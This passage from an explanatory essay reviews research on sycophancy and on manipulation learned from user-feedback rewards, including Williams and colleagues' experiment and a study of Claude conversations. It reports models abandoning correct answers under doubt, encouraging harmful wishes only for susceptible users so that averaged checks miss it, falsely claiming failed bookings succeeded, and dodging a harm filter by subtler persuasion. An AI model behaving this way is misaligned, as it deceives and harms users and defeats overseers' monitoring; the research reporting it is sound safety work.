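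The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every base model, meaning one with no fine-tuning, already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when the user only expressed doubt about a correct answer, base models mostly kept it, while the released chat models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly.

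Even this second behaviour did not come from preference training alone. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues found that base models also often gave up correct answers, but in their tests the simulated users offered arguments and citations, and the models wrote full answers instead of a single letter.

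Together, these results make it unlikely that approval is the only source of sycophancy. They are still compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a reward that favours agreement can amplify a tendency a model already has.

### Harm to a few users that averages hide

A reward based on users' approval also creates an incentive for a model to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with users simulated by language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on positive and negative ratings of its replies, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

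When all simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, so that they approved when the model encouraged a harmful wish. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart by descriptions of the users' character in the prompt, and the result held even when those descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

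Checks that average over users can easily miss such behaviour. If 2 percent of conversations contain a harmful reply, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of containing none. The harmful model might even win an A/B test. If training raised approval from 50 to 90 percent among the 2 percent of users who are susceptible and changed nothing for the others, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points. In the experiment, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

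Two safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, where the booking tool always failed, the model had learned without the filter to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

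Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users. They decided which of these users were susceptible and what those users would reward, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if such people exist and their ratings reach the training data, but it can't show how many there are or how strongly their ratings would affect a commercial model.

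In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that a reply could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A reward based on these ratings could therefore favour some replies a developer would want to discourage.

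The study measured the potential for harm, and its comparison of ratings has no control group, so people may rate these conversations highly because they were emotional or personal, regardless of the risk. Sharma and colleagues did find users who had sent messages written by Claude and later regretted it, but single transcripts rarely show what happens afterwards. Chai's experiment followed people for 30 days, but it recorded whether they came back, not whether the conversations had done them good.
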